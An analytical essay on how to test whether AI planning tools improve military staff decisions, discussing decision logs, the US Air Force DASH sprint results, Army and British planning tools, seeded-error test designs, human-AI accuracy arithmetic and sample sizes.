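> **16:10.** The commander chose the valley road, judging that a journey two hours shorter for the patients than the hill road outweighs eight kilometres in the flood path. The intelligence officer disagreed because the threat estimate has little evidence behind it, with no earlier convoys to draw on.
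>
> **05:30.** The dam level stayed steady overnight, and the commander confirmed departure.

The times show that the commander changed a first view after the staff had checked two facts. An approval log would not show this. The times also protect the commander if the convoy meets a roadblock, because anyone judging the decision afterwards will be tempted to think the roadblock was obvious beforehand. The intelligence officer's objection stays in the record for the same reason.

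If officers expect investigators to use every line of a record against them, they will write uninformative entries or hold the real discussion elsewhere. A commander can reduce this by using the records mainly for learning and by treating reported mistakes more leniently than hidden ones. However, the commander cannot guarantee how others will use the records, because a court or an inspector general may demand them.

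The US Army already learns from such records through after-action reviews, in which a unit compares what it planned with what happened, asks why they differed and decides what to change. Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi studied Israeli soldiers on navigation exercises in 2005 and found that those who reviewed their successes as well as their failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. Reviewing successes can also reveal errors in AI recommendations that did no visible harm. In the invented budget, about six errors pass in each shift, and most are of this kind. If a convoy arrives safely over a bridge that nobody inspected, staff who open the file only when something goes wrong will not discover the missed inspection.

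Reviewers also need access to the material. The senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine both reported failures. In the ship case, access will help only if a record of the analyst's exchange with the chatbot still exists. If the tool was a government system that keeps logs, an investigator can compare the manifest with the chatbot's answer line by line. If it was a commercial chatbot used through a personal account, the military may have only the finished report.

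## Testing whether decisions get better

A good record lets an investigator reconstruct one decision, but testing whether a headquarters decides better with an AI tool takes a comparison. People work the same kind of problem with and without the tool, and someone scores the results by the same rules. The best-known figures, from the US Air Force's battle lab at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, show better results for the machines. But those figures mostly measure how fast software writes a plan and whether the plan could work, and a commander with a fast, workable plan can still make a worse decision.

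### Why results and speed mislead

Good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose two roads are equal except that one carries a 5 per cent risk of a roadblock and the other 15 per cent. The first is the right choice, yet one convoy in twenty will still meet a roadblock on it. A headquarters would have to send about 137 convoys down each road to tell them apart reliably from results alone, and no commander faces the same choice that often.

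Knowing the result also distorts how people judge the decision. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that students rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse when they read that the patient had died than when they read that the operation had succeeded, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. Graders should therefore score a plan before they learn how it turned out.

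Many military problems also have no single right answer. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, evaluates planning tools for Britain's defence laboratory. It argues that plans for a whole operation are better or worse rather than correct or incorrect, and that planners can tell which only in hindsight. It proposes judging AI by its utility, meaning whether it helps planners think and improves their plans, instead of by its accuracy. That is reasonable for a question such as how much risk the hospital patients should run. But the same decision includes factual questions, such as when engineers last inspected the bridge, and a wrong date is an error even if it prompts a useful discussion. A tester can mark the factual answers right or wrong and leave the rest to judges.

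Speed is far easier to measure than decision quality, and the results are available sooner. After an Air Force experiment in May 2026, the officer in charge reported a significant acceleration in decisions while his team was still analysing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Speed risks becoming the measure of success because no other measure is available when results are announced. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns planners against relying too much on quantitative metrics.

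### Measures a tester can use

No single measure captures the quality of a decision, and each one can mislead if the tester uses it alone.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Mark the questions that have a known answer | It covers only part of the decision |
| Blind expert score | Experienced officers grade plans without knowing who or what wrote them | Graders disagree, or guess the author from the style |
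| Compliance with guidance | Count the plans that obey every order in force | A plan can obey every order and still fail |
| Errors caught | Count the seeded errors that people find and the sound statements that they reject | Someone who rejects everything catches every error |
| Confidence against accuracy | Compare how sure people are with how often they are right | Officers may not admit doubt in front of a superior |
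| Time and workload | Time the work until the order goes out, and have people rate the effort | A light workload may mean that nobody is checking |

Expert scoring is the only practical way to grade a whole plan, but it needs enough graders and something to compare the scores with. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes an evaluation in which three Brazilian fighter pilots rated 15 answers, five from each of three language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two models averaged 4.67 on the advantage of flying in pairs, and the third averaged 4.00. With three pilots, that gap is two points in total, so a change in one pilot's mood could have produced it. The pilots also didn't rate any answers by human instructors, so a 4.67 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than an instructor.

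Confidence needs a formula, because people can be right often and still be far too sure. If *p* is the probability an officer gives to an answer being right, and *o* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the Brier score is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. An officer who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right scores 0.33. Another who also gets six right but is only 60 per cent sure of each scores 0.24. An officer who knew nothing and gave every answer a 50 per cent chance would score 0.25, which is better than the first officer's score. If the tool makes officers more confident without making them right more often, this score will rise.

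Testers commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand and effort. Dantas and colleagues used it to collect their workload ratings in Brazil.

### What the Air Force measured at Nellis

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, several software teams work with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The teams build tools for one step of the battle managers' job. The Air Force ran three sprints in 2025.

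| Sprint | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Listed possible and permissible actions, from attack to rescue | Teams with tools decided seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July | Matched weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy on par with people, but some plans not viable |
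| DASH 3, September | Wrote plans combining air, space, cyber and other forces | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 per cent viable for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

The first sprint came closest to testing people with and without help. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how battle managers worked through a combat scenario unaided, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. Everyone worked in that order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Half of the teams should have started with the tools. The seven-fold gain in speed was measured for people using the software, but the error rate covers only the software.

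The second sprint showed that a large number of solutions can hide poor quality. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the department thought a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of a commander's 300 options would be invalid.

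Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, was more cautious than the press release. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle and blamed the two-week schedule for the lack of checks. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a plan might use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor would work badly. The official claim of parity could still be correct, since the people's plans may have had just as many faults.

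The 97 per cent figure came from the third sprint. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the head of the programme. In a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the winning company had put all the data into a common form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The people had about 20 pages of the same material to read, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of it.

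The 97 per cent is also the score of the best tool, while the 48 per cent describes typical human performance. The highest score in a group usually overstates how good that tool is, because it usually reflects some luck. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable. The best of the seven would still score about 93 per cent on average. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but a fair comparison would match the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

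Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force, which runs the programme, evaluated the plans, but neither it nor Henley identifies the people who rated them. Readers also can't tell how many plans the raters saw or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. "Viable" is a modest standard too. War on the Rocks explains it as whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. The hill road is viable for the convoy by that standard, even though the patients may not survive the journey.

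Ohlund's team also deliberately made conditions harder than usual for the people, giving them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and putting them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The comparison still has some value, because wars do bring unfamiliar problems, but the 48 per cent figure doesn't show how well experienced planners do their normal work. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which people added by hand as airfield closures or delays, so the third sprint was a weak test for errors like the infrared weapon in cloud.

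The sprint does support the view that software can track many constraints at once when somebody has prepared the data, and that stressed people often can't. One participant told Henley that some of the outputs were about 80 per cent solutions and a good place to start. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing the options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

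The official accounts of all three sprints give only one figure for people working with the tools, which is the gain in speed from the first sprint. The 97 per cent describes the software's plans before any officer has accepted, changed or rejected them. A later sprint had a more useful design. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes runs with and without the companies' software, and scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed as events unfolded. Changing the rules would show whether staff notice that their tool is still using the old ones. Henley gives no figures for the quality of the decisions.

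### Army plan generators and Britain's planning tools

COA-GPT, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's experimental plan generator, uses a language model to draft courses of action from a description of the mission. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich tested it in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. They compared it with other algorithms, so the result can't show whether COA-GPT plans better than a staff or helps a staff plan better. Soldiers used it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. In *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory promises to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the article contains no measured results. The laboratory plans to study how such tools change the work of a planning staff.

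A simulated battle gives a tester a clear score, but somebody has to decide what earns points. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a tool for small units that learns by fighting simulated battles. It earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and loses 0.50 for each friendly death. With ten soldiers on each side, a plan that kills all ten enemies and loses nine friendly soldiers scores

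5 + (10 × 0.45) − (9 × 0.50) = 5

apart from small adjustments for movement. The simulation counts this as a success, although few commanders would. Corbett tests whether the tool learns within six hours on a computer that a unit could own, and leaves its effect on leaders' time and mental burden to a later study with people.

An older Army project made a more careful comparison. Its software, CADET, turned a commander's rough concept into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) compared CADET's plans with those of human planners. They liken the evaluation to the Turing test, in which judges don't know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. They report that CADET's plans were similar in quality and took far less time. CADET needed about 20 seconds to produce a plan, and the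 user then typically spent 5 to 30 minutes getting it into satisfactory shape. A staff of three or four would normally take two to eight hours. The 5 to 30 minutes is the relevant figure for a headquarters, but the second and third Nellis sprints have no equivalent, because their published times for the software cover only the writing of the options.

In Britain's Machine Speed Command and Control project, which ran from 2021 to 2024, Turner and colleagues had two former planners use prototype tools to work through parts of Operation Husky, the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. One tool identified groups with an interest in an issue and suggested how each might react, which took 10 to 15 minutes per request. The other proposed conditions the operation would have to create to succeed. The planners doubted the relevance and quality of some of these proposals but found others new and useful.

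Turner and colleagues conclude that the planners and the software were more effective together than either would have been alone, but their evaluation is too weak to establish this. Both planners belonged to the research team and had seen the scenario before, researchers stood in for unfinished software, and the evidence came from watching and interviewing the planners. The researchers acknowledge this and expected only a low level of evidence from such early prototypes. They also noticed that the planners spent extra time working out where the weaker proposals had come from, which a count of plans per minute would not show.

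### A test procedure

A headquarters could answer most of the questions these trials leave open by testing its own staff on problems like the convoy with the tool it uses.

1. Write the problems, the answer key and the measures before anyone sees a result. Two experts who won't take part should agree on which orders apply and which facts are true. The tool gets the documents as a headquarters would receive them. If someone tidies them first, those hours count towards the tool's time.

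2. Run every problem with people alone, with the tool alone, and with people using the tool. Each officer does some problems with help and different ones without. Half of the officers start without the tool, and the problems rotate so that no condition gets the easy ones.

3. Seed known errors in some of the output, including omissions.

4. Vary the time available and the amount of detail separately, so that their effects don't get mixed up.

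5. Take the tool away halfway through some of the runs.

6. Put all the plans into one format and have officers from another unit grade them without knowing their origin. Slip a few plans into the pile twice to see whether a grader gives them the same mark.

7. Report every tool, every team and every run, including those in which people ignored the tool. The War Zone recalls a test from several years ago in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he thought it would endanger him.

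The participants should be serving commanders and staffs. Students can show how people tend to respond to advice, as the cadets at West Point did, but they haven't spent months using the tool or had to answer to a general for a late order.

The seeded errors should resemble mistakes that tools make. A tester could base one on the infrared weapon in cloud, another on an outdated edition of a manual, and a third on a summary that leaves out the bridge order. When the error is an omission, the staff pass if they find what is missing before they decide. Testers should seed errors only in exercises. When the run ends, the tester should tell everyone what was false and delete the altered summaries, so that nobody later uses an invented inspection date.

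To learn how a more detailed brief affects officers' judgement, the tester needs to measure how often they accept sound recommendations and how often they accept unsound ones. Suppose officers who get a short brief accept 80 per cent of the sound recommendations and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. If a detailed brief raises these rates to 90 and 40 per cent, the detail has made the tool more persuasive without helping officers tell good advice from bad. If the rates become 90 and 15 per cent, the detail has helped them do so. A trial with only sound advice could not distinguish these two outcomes, because acceptance would rise from 80 to 90 per cent in both. The tester should run both briefs under both tight and generous deadlines, because officers may make good use of detail only when they have time to read it.

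Removing the tool during an exercise shows how dependent the staff have become on it. For example, testers could shut it down at 14:30 and see whether the staff can still issue the order by 18:00 and whether they know which of the tool's claims somebody had confirmed. The right comparison is with a staff that never had the tool. A staff that loses it may struggle because the officers are out of practice or because their notes were on the screen. Leaving them a printout of the notes in half of the runs would separate the two explanations.

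One exercise can't show how habits develop over a year. War on the Rocks published a proposal for the Pentagon to make one headquarters a testbed for new staff designs. Such a headquarters could repeat the test every few months, and should also repeat it whenever the model changes.

### When the tool alone scores highest

Suppose a headquarters tests 400 cases with known answers. The tool alone gets 360 right, and people alone get 280 right. Their mistakes are independent, so people are equally accurate whether the tool is right or wrong. The cases then divide as follows:

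- In 252, both are right.
- In 108, the tool is right and the people are wrong.
- In 28, the people are right and the tool is wrong.
- In 12, both are wrong.

Now the people see the tool's advice. When they were wrong and the tool is right, they adopt its answer half the time, which corrects 54 errors. When they were right and the tool is wrong, they adopt its answer a quarter of the time, which introduces 7 new ones.

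| | Right when the tool is right (360 cases) | Right when the tool is wrong (40 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| Tool alone | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| People with the tool | 306 | 21 | 327 |

The tool clearly helps overall, raising people's score by 47. But in the 40 cases where the tool is wrong, they make 21 correct decisions with the tool and 28 without it. A trial that reports only the total would hide this, so the test needs deliberately planted errors and a separate score for those cases.

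The tool alone still does better than the people who use it. They get the right answer in 21 cases where the tool is wrong, but in 54 cases they reject its right answer and stay wrong. To beat the tool, they would have to accept right advice in more than 81 per cent of the cases where they were initially wrong, while still being misled by wrong advice only a quarter of the time. This pattern is common outside the armed forces. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

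Review prevents 21 of the tool's errors but adds 54 rejections of good advice. If every mistake were equally harmful and the tool kept performing as it has, letting it answer these questions unreviewed would give the best results. Review is worth having when an error it prevents would do more than 54/21, or about 2.6, times as much harm as a rejection it adds. It easily meets that standard if a tool error sends buses across an unsafe bridge and a mistaken rejection sends them on a harmless detour. But if officers reject a correct warning about the bridge, their mistake is just as dangerous as the tool's. The tester therefore has to count the mistakes and grade how serious each one is.

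The tool's record may not hold either. If people's accuracy and habits stay the same and the tool is right in a share *t* of cases, the people using it are right in a share

0.525 + 0.325*t*

At *t* = 0.9, people with the tool are right in 81.75 per cent of cases, or 327 in 400. They do better than the tool alone if its accuracy is below about 78 per cent, but if it is below about 54 per cent, they would do better without the tool. A tool that scores 90 per cent on prepared documents could fall below 78 per cent when the documents are incomplete or an enemy has planted false reports.

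Assuming independent mistakes favours the reviewers, because cases the tool gets wrong may also be hard for people. Suppose people alone still get 280 cases right, but only 12 of the 40 cases the tool gets wrong, instead of 28. With the same habits, people using the tool get 323 right, almost the same total as before, but they correct only 9 of its errors, less than half as many as before. The harm ratio that justifies review rises from 2.6 to about 5.

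The headquarters could also send each disagreement between an officer and the tool for an independent check, such as a call to the engineers, instead of defaulting to either view. In the original example, they disagree in 136 cases, and the tool is wrong in 28 of those. If the checks always found the truth, the score would rise to 388, leaving only the 12 cases in which both were wrong. At 15 minutes each, 136 checks would take 34 hours, nearly all the time that the three reviewers in the earlier budget have in a shift. A headquarters without that much time could check the disagreements with the most serious consequences first.

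None of this applies to choices that rest on values, such as how to weigh the patients against the other passengers, because there is no reference answer to score those choices against.

### How many officers a test needs

Small trials can miss large differences. Suppose a tester wants to know whether officers follow wrong advice 4 per cent of the time with one format and 9 per cent with another, roughly the raw rates for cadets and civilians that Kahn and colleagues reported. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. The number of trials in each group is then about

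*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.04 and *p*₂ = 0.09, this comes to about 377. Trials count towards this figure only if they contain a seeded error, because the others have no wrong advice to follow.

Giving 76 officers five errors each would supply that many trials, but it isn't enough. A careless officer tends to be careless each time, so five answers from one person tell the tester less than one answer from each of five people. If answers within a person correlate at 0.2, the tester has to multiply the number of trials by

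1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

That makes about 679 trials, or 136 officers in each group and 272 in all. A larger difference would take fewer officers to detect. About 65 per group would be enough if the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, as Kahn and colleagues estimated for trials in which the advice was wrong.

The test must also mix the errors with correct summaries, or the officers will suspect everything. If one summary in ten is wrong, an officer must read 50 to encounter five errors, which takes twelve and a half hours at 15 minutes each. Making one in four wrong cuts this to five hours. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, so the shorter test will probably make the officers look more careful than they are in normal work.

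A single headquarters can't meet these numbers, but it can find a serious weakness. Ten officers with five seeded errors each give 50 trials, which provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. If no officer follows an error, the true rate of following errors could still be as high as about 10 per cent. If the officers follow 20 of the 50, that is enough evidence for the headquarters to change its procedures at once.

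The figure of 136 also applies only if the officers work separately. When eight of them reach one decision together, the tester gets one result, so the experiment would need 272 full staffs, which no army will lend. A practical compromise is to use a large test to measure how often individual officers catch errors, and to watch a few complete staffs to see whether an officer who spots an error can get the commander to act on it. Ten brigades using the same problems and seeded errors could each supply 28 officers for the large test, 14 for each group. The brigades should plan for a few more officers, because those in one brigade share training and habits, so their answers will correlate too.
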